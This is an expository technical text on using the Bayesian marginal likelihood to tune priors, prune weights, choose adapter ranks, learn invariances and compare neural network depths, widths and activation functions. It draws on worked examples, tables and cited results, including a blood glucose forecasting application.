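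## Setting prior strength and removing weights by marginal likelihood

Comparing two depths or widths requires training a network for each. Prior strength is continuous, so gradient ascent on an estimate of the marginal likelihood can adjust it during a single training run, using only the training data. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. A suitable prior can also make some architectural choices, such as width, continuous, so the same method can tune them.

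### Why the training objective can't set its own penalty

Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, point out that if training adjusted the prior precision $\alpha$ along with the weights, the usual objective, loss plus $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, would be lowest at $\alpha = 0$ whatever the data. Restoring the term that training leaves out, $-\frac{d}{2}\log\alpha$ for $d$ weights, causes the opposite problem, because with all the weights at zero the objective falls without limit as $\alpha$ grows.

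Laplace's estimate of the marginal likelihood has neither problem. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the curvature penalty drives the estimate to minus infinity. As $\alpha$ grows, the estimate approaches the log-likelihood of a network with all its weights at zero, which is finite. Setting its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\lVert \hat w\rVert^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the degrees of freedom from the 2015 criterion, which roughly counts the directions that the data determine. For the ten observations with an average of 0.8, the solution is $\alpha = 1.85$, a prior standard deviation of 0.73, which is where the Bayes factor peaked.

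Both $\gamma$ and the trained weights depend on $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ has to be found iteratively. In 1992 MacKay proposed training the network, updating $\alpha$, retraining from scratch and repeating until nothing changed. This is too slow for modern networks.

### The online algorithm

Immer and colleagues adjust the prior during training instead. Each layer has its own precision, which starts at 1. The algorithm runs as follows.

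1. Train the network for one epoch (one pass through the data) on the MAP objective, holding the precisions fixed.
2. Every $F$ epochs, after an optional burn-in period, compute the Laplace estimate at the current weights. This takes one full pass through the training data.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take $K$ gradient steps that raise the estimate. The steps change every layer's precision and either the noise level, in regression, or the softmax temperature, a number that divides a classifier's outputs before they become probabilities.
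4. Go back to step 1 with the new settings.

On images they used $F = 10$ and $K = 100$. The hundred steps add little computation because they reuse the curvature from step 2. The weights are not at a peak when step 2 runs. Lin and colleagues studied this problem and showed that if the weights and settings both stop changing, the algorithm has reached the same kind of stopping point as MacKay's retraining.

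For a ResNet, the method tuned about 400 settings in one run. A grid with six values for each would have about $10^{311}$ combinations. With Kronecker-factored curvature, training took about twice as long as an ordinary run, and in that time a validation search could try only two combinations.

### Results on regression and images

Immer and colleagues compared their method with published validation results on eight small regression data sets. Every network had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units. The table gives the negative log-likelihood per test example, so lower is better.

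| Data set | One network, validation search | Laplace averaging, validation search | One network, marginal likelihood (full GGN) | One network, marginal likelihood (KFAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boston | 2.71 | 2.57 | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| concrete | 3.17 | 3.05 | 3.06 | 3.13 |
| energy | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| kin8nm | −1.09 | −1.23 | −1.14 | −1.13 |
| naval | −5.75 | −6.40 | −6.93 | −6.88 |
| power | 2.82 | 2.83 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
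| wine | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| yacht | 2.30 | 1.01 | 5.89 | 1.48 |

Among single networks, the full GGN did better than validation search on seven of the eight sets, though its margin on boston is well within noise. It clearly failed on yacht, where the network gave a typical test value a density about 36 times lower than under validation search. The standard error on yacht was 1.25, against 0.12 or less on the other sets, so some of the ten random splits probably went much worse than others.

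Yacht is the smallest of the eight sets, with 308 examples. The less exact KFAC approximation did much better on it, so a more accurate curvature matrix doesn't guarantee better settings. Lin and colleagues tested five sets, including yacht, and the online method was best or close to best on all of them. They averaged over a linearised posterior, whereas Immer and colleagues predicted from single networks, which are penalised heavily if the tuned noise level is too small. That may explain why the results differ, but neither paper tested it.

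On CIFAR-10, the online method raised a ResNet's accuracy from 83.73% to 86.11% and its test log-likelihood per image from −1.06 to −0.60. A plain convolutional network improved from 77.41% to 80.46%. Convolutional networks gained less than one percentage point on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The ResNet comparison is weaker than it looks because the baseline's settings came from an earlier paper, not from a validation search on this task. When both methods used augmented training images, the baseline matched the online method's accuracy, but the online method still gave better probabilities.

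Scientists outside machine learning have started to use the method. *Machine Learning-Driven Analysis of kSZ Maps to Predict CMB Optical Depth τ* (2025) describes training a network this way to estimate the optical depth, with several runs that differed in learning rate and other settings, and keeping the run with the highest marginal likelihood on the training data. The learning rate is not part of the prior or the likelihood, so the exact marginal likelihood doesn't depend on it. If two runs differ only in learning rate, their estimated marginal likelihoods differ because of where training stopped, the prior it arrived at and the error of the approximation.

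### A faster objective that is no longer a marginal likelihood

Harvey and colleagues tune the prior with a variational bound instead, which avoids the Hessian. Their approximate posterior is a Gaussian with one variance shared by all the weights. For a linear model with a fixed number of examples and a prior variance of 1, they proved that the best shared variance approaches 1 as the number of weights grows, so the approximate posterior becomes as wide as the prior and the model underfits. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned this way on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images reached only 28.6% accuracy.

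Their remedy multiplies the log-likelihood by the ratio of weights to examples, which raised the accuracy to 87.3%. For a network with 23 million weights and 1,000 images, this amounts to counting every image 23,000 times. This is a practical tuning rule, but the objective is no longer a lower bound on the marginal likelihood of the actual data.

The time savings are large. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-10 took the following times, with each method also trying four learning rates.

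| Method | One run | Whole search |
|---|---|---|
| MAP training, grid of 36 prior settings | 37 minutes | 88.5 hours |
| Online Laplace (diagonal curvature) | 70 minutes | 4.7 hours |
| Reweighted variational bound | 33 minutes | 2.2 hours |

Accuracy was comparable to that of the grid search, and better on some small data sets. Harvey and colleagues note that only continuous settings in the prior or likelihood can be learned using gradients. Discrete settings still need a separate run for each candidate.

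### Switching off weights and units

Giving each weight or group of weights its own precision leads to automatic relevance determination, in which the marginal likelihood decides which groups the model needs. Linear regression with uncorrelated inputs shows how it works. Suppose the least-squares estimate of a weight is $m$, with squared standard error $1/g$. Under a prior precision $\alpha$, the estimate has a Gaussian distribution with variance $1/\alpha + 1/g$, so the marginal likelihood is highest at

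$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = m^2 - \frac{1}{g}$$

if the right side is positive. Otherwise the best $\alpha$ is infinite, the prior allows no value except zero, and the weight disappears.

For the ten observations, $0.64 - 0.1 = 0.54$, which again gives a standard deviation of 0.73. If their average had been 0.3, the result would be negative ($0.09 - 0.1 = -0.01$), and the best model would fix the mean at zero. Maximizing the marginal likelihood therefore keeps a weight only if its estimate is more than one standard error from zero.

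One can give all the weights leaving a hidden unit a single prior precision. If the unit barely helps fit the data, its weights are small, so the update raises their precision. The stronger penalty shrinks the weights further, which raises the precision again, until the unit contributes almost nothing. One can therefore start with a wide layer and let training narrow it, instead of training a separate network for each width. The layer cannot grow beyond its starting width, and removing an entire layer works only if a skip connection can carry the signal past it.

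### Pruning

In *Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor*, Dhahri, Immer and colleagues (2024) used the online algorithm to make networks easier to prune. They tried a single prior precision for the whole network and separate precisions for each layer, unit or weight. For removing individual weights, they recommend giving each weight its own precision and using a diagonal approximation to the curvature.

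After training, they remove the weights with the lowest scores

$$S_p = P_{pp}\, w_p^2 ,$$

where $P_{pp}$ is the curvature of the loss for weight $p$ plus its prior precision. In a quadratic approximation, half of this score is how much the training objective would rise if that weight alone became zero. The curvature is already available from training. The table shows the accuracy of ResNets on CIFAR-10 after pruning.

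| Weights removed | Ordinary training, lowest scores | Marginal likelihood, lowest scores | Ordinary training, smallest weights | Marginal likelihood, smallest weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.1% | 90.8% | 88.2% | 91.6% |
| 90% | 64.1% | 90.7% | 61.6% | 89.2% |
| 95% | 37.5% | 90.0% | 32.9% | 81.8% |
| 99% | 17.3% | 66.3% | 16.1% | 41.8% |

Most of the benefit comes from the training rather than the score, since removing the smallest weights also works much better after marginal-likelihood training. Further training after pruning, which the table leaves out, recovers some of the accuracy that ordinary networks lose, but Dhahri and colleagues found that these networks still didn't catch up fully. Removing whole units from a small convolutional network cut its computation and memory by a factor of 10 to 20, with a small loss of accuracy.

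The user still chooses how many weights to remove. Maximizing the marginal likelihood shrinks the unneeded weights, but gradient steps don't make a weight's prior precision infinite, so there is no natural cutoff between the weights to keep and those to drop.

### The rank and prior of language-model adapters

Choosing the rank of a low-rank adapter is a similar problem. Each adapter is a product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and its rank, the number of columns in $B$, corresponds to width. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (Doyle, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies relevance determination to the rank with a variational bound. All the weights in one rank direction share a noise-to-signal ratio, and training drops directions whose ratio grows too large.

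They started from rank 16 on seven language-understanding tasks. The average rank that remained was 2.3 on RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, and 15.9 on MNLI, which has about 390,000. This fits the theory, since selection by marginal likelihood should keep more directions when there are more data. Accuracy on RTE was 87.1%, against 82.9% for an ordinary adapter of rank 2.

The dependence on the starting rank is harder to defend. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, the method kept 63% of the directions whether it started from 8 or 16, which is about five and ten directions respectively. If the data determined the rank, the number of directions should stay the same, yet Doyle and colleagues take the constant percentage as a sign that the method finds structure in the task. The user also sets the weight on the penalty term by hand, which gives some control over the rank. *BaRA*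 (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the effective rank vary with the layer and the input.

*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) presents a strong alternative to the marginal likelihood for setting the strength of an adapter's prior. The method estimates that strength before fine-tuning starts. All the training labels depend on the same unknown update to the weights, so the pretrained model's errors on different examples should be correlated, and the prior variance can be estimated from the size of the correlation. The calculation takes at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning.

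They tested it on RoBERTa-large with four text-classification tasks. It gave a lower test log-loss than marginal-likelihood tuning in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples. Searching on validation data lowered the loss by a further 0.03 to 0.09 nats. The marginal likelihood was used to set the prior only after fine-tuning, so the result doesn't count against using it during training. The new estimate can't be used to choose the rank, because it identifies only the variance of the entries of $BA$, and a higher rank with a narrower prior gives the same variance.

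### Learning invariances

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a small rotation. Building this invariance into a network restricts the functions it can compute, and a restricted model can't fit the training data better than the flexible model that contains it. Maximum likelihood therefore gives no reason to choose the restriction.

The marginal likelihood can favour a rigid model over a flexible one. Suppose a data set contains $n$ images, each with a rotated copy, and every label is yes or no. A flexible model treats the two labels in a pair as independent, so it gives each possible pair of labels a prior probability of 1/4. An invariant model gives both images the same label, so yes/yes and no/no each have prior probability 1/2. If the labels match in every pair, both models can fit the data perfectly, but the Bayes factor is $2^n$ in favour of the invariant one.

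*Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2022) applied this to deep networks. The network averages its outputs over randomly transformed copies of each image. Six numbers set the ranges of horizontal shift, vertical shift, rotation, horizontal scaling, vertical scaling and shear. All six start at zero, and the online algorithm adjusts them together with the prior precisions. Because the averaging happens before the loss, each image counts once and the likelihood is proper, unlike with ordinary data augmentation.

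On versions of MNIST with known rotations, shifts or scalings, a fully connected network learned the right kind of transformation and about the right amount. Learning invariances raised a ResNet's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 84.2%, and a wider ResNet's from 85.2% to 92.0%. Augerino, an earlier method that adds a fixed reward for wider transformations to the training loss, reached 79.0% and 87.7% on the same two networks. On fully rotated images, a ResNet with learned invariances matched the plain ResNet's accuracy using a tenth of the data.

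The gains are measured against networks without augmentation, so they don't show that learned transformations beat the flips and crops that practitioners usually pick by hand. The method can also learn the wrong invariance. On enlarged or shrunk CIFAR-10 images, it sometimes learned shifts, possibly because its six ranges vary independently and can't represent scaling by the same amount in both directions.

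### Overfitting the marginal likelihood

Tuning many settings on the training data can overfit them, even if the objective is a marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues demonstrate this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that has a mean function $m$ and a matrix $K$ describing how outputs at different inputs vary together. For $N$ outputs $t$, its log marginal likelihood is exactly

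$$-\tfrac12 (t-m)^\top K^{-1}(t-m) - \tfrac12\log\det K - \tfrac{N}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

They made the mean a small neural network and trained it by maximising this expression. Only the determinant penalises complexity, and it doesn't contain $m$, so training the mean is least squares weighted by $K^{-1}$, with no penalty. The network overfitted and made confident, wrong predictions away from the training data. If $m$ passes through every training point, shrinking $K$ raises the marginal likelihood further.

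The same happens with the ten observations if we tune both the centre and the width of the prior. All the prior probability ends up on the observed average, and the marginal likelihood then equals the maximum likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues warn that MacKay's advice to keep adding models when the best one predicts badly could easily lead to the same result.

Zero-centred priors are safer because their means can't be tuned to match the fitted weights, but the number of separate precisions still matters. Suppose a linear regression has 1,000 uncorrelated inputs that have no effect on the outcome. If each weight has its own precision, about 32% of the weights stay in the model by chance, and tuning the precisions raises the log marginal likelihood by about 120 on average compared with leaving all the inputs out. With a single shared precision, the average gain is about 0.25. One precision per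 layer is therefore much less risky than one per weight.

Tuning the prior by marginal likelihood can also cause underfitting. Lotfi and colleagues describe a case where the weights that predict best are large, while some small weights fit moderately well. A prior wide enough to include the large weights also covers many settings that fit badly, which lowers the average likelihood, so maximizing the marginal likelihood selects a narrow prior that nearly excludes the best weights. With more data, the higher likelihood of the best weights outweighs this penalty. The bias is therefore worst on small data sets, where avoiding a validation set is most useful.

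## What the marginal likelihood says about depth, width and activation functions

All the estimates so far are approximations, and many get worse as networks grow. But for networks that are infinitely wide, linear or very small, the integral over the weights has an exact or nearly exact answer. These cases show which architectures a correctly computed marginal likelihood favours, and why.

### Infinitely wide networks

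If a network's weights are drawn from the prior, with the prior variance of the outgoing weights divided by the width, each output is a sum of many small terms, and its distribution approaches a Gaussian as the width grows. Radford Neal showed this in the 1990s for networks with one hidden layer, and the argument extends to deeper ones. In the limit, the outputs for any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, so the network is a Gaussian process with mean zero. Its kernel, the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, depends on the inputs, the depth, the activation function and the prior variances of the weights and biases.

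For training outputs without noise, the log marginal likelihood is therefore the Gaussian-process formula from the discussion of overfitting, with $m = 0$ and with $K$ containing the kernel value for every pair of training inputs. Gaussian noise adds its variance to each diagonal entry of $K$. The formula has no term for the number of weights, because the weights have already been integrated out. It is exact for regression, but classification needs a further approximation because class labels don't have a Gaussian likelihood.

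Consider ReLU networks without biases, with prior variances chosen so that every output has variance 1. For two inputs of equal length, the kernel then contains only one unknown, the correlation $\rho$ between the two outputs. Each hidden layer changes it to

$$\rho' = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)\right).$$

If the inputs are orthogonal, a network with no hidden layers gives them independent outputs, so $\rho = 0$. The probability density of observing 1 for both outputs is

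$$\frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{1+\rho}\right),$$

and for outputs of 1 and −1 the exponent becomes $-1/(1-\rho)$. The table gives Bayes factors against the network with no hidden layers.

| Hidden layers | Correlation | Bayes factor, outputs 1 and 1 | Bayes factor, outputs 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.318 | 1.34 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 1.83 | 0.27 |

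A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so even two unrelated inputs produce somewhat similar hidden activity, and each further layer makes it more similar. A deeper ReLU network therefore has a prior that favours functions with similar outputs for different inputs. This raises its marginal likelihood when the observed outputs are similar and lowers it when they aren't. With outputs of 1 and 0.5, the marginal likelihood peaks at ten hidden layers, with a Bayes factor of 1.7.

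When the two outputs are exactly equal, there is no peak. As depth increases, the correlation approaches 1 and the density at (1, 1) grows without limit, because the prior concentrates on functions that give both inputs the same output. The growth is unlimited only because the model assumes no noise. With a noise variance of 0.1, the Bayes factor for outputs of 1 and 1 can't exceed 3.7 at any depth.

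### Changing the activation function

The same calculation works for other activation functions. Again the inputs are orthogonal, and the prior variances keep the output variance at 1.

| One hidden layer of | Correlation | Bayes factor, outputs 1 and 1 | Bayes factor, outputs 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 0.318 | 1.34 | 0.66 |
| Logistic sigmoid | 0.852 | 3.0 | 0.006 |

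The tanh function is symmetric around zero, so positive and negative activity cancel on average, and orthogonal inputs keep uncorrelated outputs however many layers the network has. These two data points therefore provide no evidence about the depth of a tanh network. The sigmoid's values lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, which gives the activations for all inputs a large common component. If the two observed outputs are 1 and −1, the Bayes factor for ReLU over the sigmoid is about 110 to 1.

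Activation functions also differ in how they treat inputs that are already similar. The error function, an S-shaped curve much like tanh, has an exact formula for its kernel. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, one layer of error functions lowers it to 0.466, while a ReLU layer raises it to 0.609. The Bayes factor for ReLU over the error function is then 1.19 if the outputs are equal and 0.56 if they are opposite. So the marginal likelihood does distinguish between activation functions, as the 2015 claim requires, but which function has the higher marginal likelihood depends on their kernels and the data.

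### Depth and the prior variance of the weights

All these examples keep the output variance at 1, which requires a carefully chosen prior in a deep network. A ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero, which halves its mean square. A weight variance of 2 divided by the width exactly compensates for this. With 1.8 instead of 2, every layer multiplies the variance by 0.9, so it falls to 0.005 after 50 layers. With 2.2, it rises to 117.

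Suppose the training set is a single input with an output of 1. The balanced 50-layer network beats the network with too much variance by a Bayes factor of 6.6, and the one with too little by about $6 \times 10^{40}$. Too much variance spreads the prior thinly over many possible outputs, which lowers the marginal likelihood relatively little, whereas too little concentrates the prior so close to zero that an output of 1 is almost impossible.

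In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida (2021) call the balanced setting criticality and show that Bayesian model comparison favours it in sufficiently deep networks of infinite width. With two inputs, the prior has to give a moderate variance to both the average of the two outputs and their difference, which puts two conditions on the prior variances. They find that some activation functions, such as the logistic sigmoid and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), have no critical setting, while ReLU and tanh do. Among very deep fully connected networks of infinite width, the marginal likelihood will therefore generally favour ReLU or tanh over the sigmoid, whatever prior variances the sigmoid network uses.

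Roberts and Yaida suggest comparing fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers in the same way. They expect the Bayes factor to favour the convolutional network on data where nearby pixels are related, but they leave the calculation to the reader.

The infinite-width limit also leaves out feature learning. Roberts and Yaida show that in this limit the posterior distribution of activity in the hidden layers is the same as the prior, so the hidden layers learn nothing from the data. Observations of one output have no effect on predictions of another. A Bayes factor between two such networks therefore compares fixed kernels and can't favor an architecture for learning features well.

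### Deep linear networks

*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2023) gives an exact formula for the marginal likelihood of finite-width linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another with no activation function. It assumes a single output, no noise, at least as many input dimensions as training examples, and independent Gaussian priors in which each weight has variance $\sigma^2$ divided by the number of units feeding its layer. Under these assumptions, the formula holds for any depth, widths and training set. It uses special functions called Meijer G-functions, but simpler expressions follow when the data set and the network are both large.

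The linear network computes $\theta^\top x$ for some vector $\theta$, however many layers it has. Adding layers changes the prior on $\theta$ but not the set of functions the network can compute, so we can study depth's effect on the prior in isolation.

The training data directly determine $\theta$ only in the directions that the training inputs span. With no hidden layers, the components of $\theta$ are independent under the prior, so the fit in those directions gives no information about the others. With hidden layers, all the components share random factors from the later matrices, so if the observed part of $\theta$ is long, the unobserved part is probably long too.

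The natural estimate of the full squared length is

$$\nu = \frac{\lVert\theta_*\rVert^2}{N/d},$$

where $\theta_*$ is the shortest vector that fits the data and $d$ is the number of inputs. If the examples cover a quarter of the input directions and $\theta_*$ has a squared length of 1, the estimate is 4.

The prior's expected squared length is $\sigma^{2(L+1)}$ for $L$ hidden layers, and the marginal likelihood is highest when this equals $\nu$. For $\nu = 4$, the best $\sigma^2$ is 4 with no hidden layers, 2 with one, 1.15 with nine and 1.01 with 99. Hanin and Zlokapa prove that, as the data set grows, every architecture with its best $\sigma^2$ makes the same predictions. The leading terms of the log marginal likelihood are then also the same at every depth, and the remaining differences grow only logarithmically, so the marginal likelihood hardly distinguishes between depths.

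### Why infinite depth wins when the prior is fixed

The picture changes if $\sigma^2$ has to stay the same for every data set. The best value for a given depth approaches 1 as the depth increases, whatever the data, so Hanin and Zlokapa fix $\sigma^2 = 1$ and ask which depth is best. For hidden layers of equal width $n$, with $n$ much larger than both $L$ and $N$, the answer depends on a single quantity,

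$$\kappa = \frac{L N}{n},$$

which they call the effective depth of the posterior. A product of $L$ random matrices of width $n$ behaves roughly like a matrix of rank $n/L$, so $\kappa$ compares the number of examples with the number of directions that survive the multiplication.

The log marginal likelihood falls short of its maximum by

$$\frac{N}{2}\left(t - \log(1+t) + \frac{\kappa t^2}{2}\right), \qquad (1+t)\,e^{\kappa t} = \nu ,$$

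apart from logarithmic terms. With $\nu = 4$, 1,000 examples and a width of 100,000, the formula gives the following values.

| Hidden layers | Effective depth | Shortfall in nats | Variance scale in unobserved directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 807 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1 | 266 | 2.22 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 44 | 3.55 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5 | 3.95 |

The last column should be 4, the estimate from the data. A network with no hidden layers stays at the prior value of 1, while deeper networks learn a value close to 4. The shortfall shrinks as effective depth increases, so the marginal likelihood is highest at infinite depth. The width is in the denominator of $\kappa$, so halving the width helps as much as doubling the number of layers. In this regime, a narrower network has a higher marginal likelihood than a wider one of the same depth.

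The 807 nats come from a badly chosen scale. A network with no hidden layers and $\sigma^2 = 4$ has no shortfall at this level of approximation, so changing $\sigma^2$ achieves about as much as adding 10,000 layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the squared length of $\theta$ by the average of $n$ squared standard Gaussians, which has mean 1 and variance $2/n$. After $L$ layers, the logarithm of the squared length has a variance of about $2L/n$. (Hanin and Zlokapa print half that value, which doesn't match their own formula for the marginal likelihood.) A deep prior is therefore spread over a wide range of scales, which makes it easy for the data to correct the scale, while a shallow prior with the same $\sigma^2$ is concentrated near one scale that may be wrong.

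When the depth, the width and the number of examples all grow in proportion, the fixed prior gives the same predictions as a tuned one. A network with fixed depth then has a lower marginal likelihood than one whose depth grows with its width, by a factor that grows exponentially with the width. Choosing the wrong ratio of depth to width lowers the marginal likelihood by only a constant factor. Hanin and Zlokapa present this as a principled reason to prefer deep networks when the prior can't depend on the data. The reason is weaker if one is willing to tune $\sigma^2$ by empirical Bayes.

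### What carries over to nonlinear networks

In a linear network of infinite width with $\sigma^2 = 1$, the correlation between two outputs is the same at every depth, so all depths have the same marginal likelihood. The preference for infinite depth in linear networks therefore comes entirely from finite width, and it doesn't carry over in the same form to ReLU networks. In a ReLU network, depth changes the correlation even at infinite width, and the marginal likelihood may be higher for deeper or shallower networks, depending on the data.

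Tuning the scale doesn't remove this difference. In the example with two orthogonal inputs, suppose we set each ReLU network's output variance to the value that maximises its marginal likelihood. The Bayes factor for two hidden layers over none is then 1.72 when the outputs agree and 0.58 when they are opposite, close to the earlier 1.60 and 0.43. Choosing the depth of a ReLU network means making an assumption about which inputs should have similar outputs, and no single scale parameter can replace that assumption.

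The results also depend on having fewer examples than input dimensions. With more examples, a noise-free linear network has only one possible $\theta$, so depth cannot affect its predictions. Hanin and Zlokapa add that their results concern Bayesian inference, not gradient descent.

For nonlinear networks, Roberts and Yaida treat finite width as a small correction to the Gaussian process. If one unit in a layer has an unusually large value, large values become more likely in the other units of that layer. This effect is proportional to the ratio of depth to width. With the correction, the hidden layers learn from the data and the outputs influence one another's predictions, neither of which happens in the infinite-width limit. In the linear case, the same ratio controlled how much the network could learn about scale from the data.

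Their chapter on Bayesian learning compares models at infinite width and uses the finite-width corrections mainly to study the posterior. Adding these corrections to a marginal likelihood would require a table with an entry for every group of four training examples, or $10^{12}$ entries for 1,000 examples.

The correction is small only when the network's width is much larger than the number of training examples, which is rarely true in practice. Ariosto's doctoral thesis, *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), studies the proportional regime, where the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of units per layer. Its results include a closed formula for the test error of a network with one hidden layer on regression, and an approximate expression for the partition function of deeper networks. The partition function is the physicists' name for the normalising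 constant of the posterior, so this expression approximates the marginal likelihood.

Ariosto also links deep networks in this regime to Student's t-processes. A t-process is a Gaussian process whose overall scale is random, much as hidden layers make the scale of a linear network random. Suppose 1,000 outputs are typically twice as large as a Gaussian process with a fixed scale predicts. The Gaussian process then loses 807 nats of log marginal likelihood, the same as the linear network with no hidden layers, while a t-process can adjust its scale and loses only a few.

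In 2024, the two researchers who solved the linear case extended their calculation to weakly nonlinear networks, whose activation function gets closer to a straight line as the number of layers increases. The number of layers times the number of examples, divided by the width, again measures how far the network departs from a fixed kernel. Strongly nonlinear networks with many layers, such as ordinary ReLU networks, still have no known exact formula for the marginal likelihood at finite width.

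### Priors over the architecture itself

Comparing architectures one at a time requires a marginal likelihood for each. The alternative is to put a prior on the architecture and infer it along with the weights. *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning* (Polson and Ročková, 2018) does this for ReLU networks.

Each weight has a spike-and-slab prior, so it is either exactly zero (the spike) or drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1 (the slab). Given the number of nonzero weights, all patterns of connections are equally likely. The prior on that number falls exponentially. The prior on the width covers whole-number multiples of 12 times the number of inputs and falls even faster for large widths.

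The prior already penalizes complexity strongly. Suppose a network has a million possible connections and uses 1,000 of them. Specifying which ones takes about 7.9 nats per connection, more than BIC's penalty of 5.4 nats per weight with 50,000 examples. But the prior's penalty applies only to connections in use, so the unused 999,000 add almost nothing.

The theorem concerns how fast the posterior approaches the true function. A function of $p$ inputs has smoothness $\alpha$ if, roughly speaking, it has $\alpha$ well-behaved derivatives. With $n$ examples, no method can guarantee an error below about $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+p)}$ for every such function. Polson and Ročková prove that their posterior reaches this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, without $\alpha$ being specified in advance. The posterior probability of networks with more than about the optimal number of units or connections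 goes to zero as $n$ grows.

The optimal number of connections grows roughly as $n^{p/(2\alpha+p)}$. With four inputs and 50,000 examples, this is about 1,400 for smoothness $\alpha = 1$ and 76 for $\alpha = 3$, before constants and logarithms. A smoother function needs fewer connections, and we can infer its smoothness from the data.

The theorem, however, puts no prior on depth and instead calculates it from the number of examples and inputs. For four inputs and 50,000 examples, the formula gives 68 layers. Depth can be fixed in advance because the required depth doesn't depend on the smoothness. The result therefore supports Bayesian selection of width and sparsity but doesn't show that the posterior can choose a depth.

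To motivate deep networks, Polson and Ročková report an experiment with ordinary gradient descent on 40,401 points from a polynomial of two inputs. A network with 11 layers and 39 units had a validation error of 0.011, compared with 0.09 for a single layer of 2,048 units. The comparison did not use the marginal likelihood.

The theorem also assumes that the number of inputs stays fixed as the data grow, the noise variance is known and the posterior is exact. It provides no algorithm for sampling over millions of possible connection patterns. At realistic sample sizes, the constants and logarithmic factors it leaves out could matter more than the rate.

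### Small networks measured by sampling

Nested sampling can compute the marginal likelihood of a small nonlinear network without assuming that the posterior is Gaussian or has a single peak. In 2020, Kamran Javid and colleagues applied it to the Boston housing data, using networks with up to 156 weights, a little beyond the method's usual limit. The networks had zero to four hidden layers and used either tanh or ReLU. The researchers fixed the prior for some networks and treated its width as unknown for others.

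The ReLU networks had consistently higher marginal likelihoods than the tanh networks. This measurement is more direct than any Laplace estimate, but it comes from one small regression problem. The kernel calculations don't imply the same ranking on every data set, since ReLU's advantage depends on whether dissimilar inputs tend to have similar outputs.

Javid and colleagues also averaged the predictions of different architectures, weighting each network by its marginal likelihood, and the average predicted better than the individual networks. With so few data, the posterior probability is spread over several architectures rather than concentrated on one, as it is with 50,000 images.

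### An application to blood glucose forecasting

*Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting* (Islam, Deighan and colleagues, 2026) uses the marginal likelihood on networks far too large for nested sampling. The networks predict the glucose level of a person with type 1 diabetes from past glucose readings, meals and insulin doses. They are temporal convolutional networks, which slide filters along a time series. Deeper layers space the filters' inputs more widely, so the network can take in a day or more of history.

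A preliminary study on a simulated patient estimated the marginal likelihood of 136 architectures that differed in depth and filter spacing. The marginal likelihood was highest in an intermediate region and did not keep rising as networks became deeper or used a longer stretch of past input.

Their selection procedure sorts the candidate networks into levels by number of weights and starts with the smallest networks. Within each level, it ranks the networks by estimated marginal likelihood and tests only the top ones on held-out data. The search stops if one passes and otherwise moves up a level.

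The main experiment used ten simulated adults and 61 candidate networks in six levels. In each of five rounds, eight adults supplied the training data and the other two served as unseen patients. Each unseen patient also supplied four days of data to adapt the network. A network passed if its score was at or below 14.5 in every one-hour forecast on the fifth day. The score is the average negative log-density of the true readings, omitting a constant.

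No network with fewer than 30,000 weights passed. At the next level, the network with the highest marginal likelihood differed between rounds, and most of the top candidates failed. One network with 47,779 weights passed every test. The candidates tried at the level above, with 100,000 to 400,000 weights, also failed.

Islam and colleagues then compared this choice with ordinary selection by average validation score, for two patients and 19 of the candidates. The network with the best average validation score was about three times as large, with 148,729 weights. They used both networks to make forecasts for a sixth day that neither selection method had used.

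| Network | Patient | Mean score | Worst score | Typical error (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47,779 weights | 3 | 8.44 | 13.73 | 9.33 |
| 148,729 weights | 3 | 8.52 | 14.38 | 13.51 |
| 47,779 weights | 4 | 7.98 | 14.41 | 7.98 |
| 148,729 weights | 4 | 6.86 | 16.71 | 5.28 |

The smaller network was better for one patient, and the larger one had the better average for the other. Only the larger network exceeded the limit, in one of its 48 forecasts. But the smaller network's worst score was 14.41, so a limit of 14.4 would have rejected it too. The limit was set empirically and has no clinical basis. It is also loose, because a forecast can pass even if its errors are typically about five times the network's predicted standard deviation.

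Applied to recorded data, the same procedure accepted a network with 26,729 weights at the fourth level. The search used three days of data from each of four patients, and the test used one day from a fifth. The network passed in all 24 forecast windows with a limit of 15, but it would have failed in two with a limit of 12 and in five with a limit of 10.

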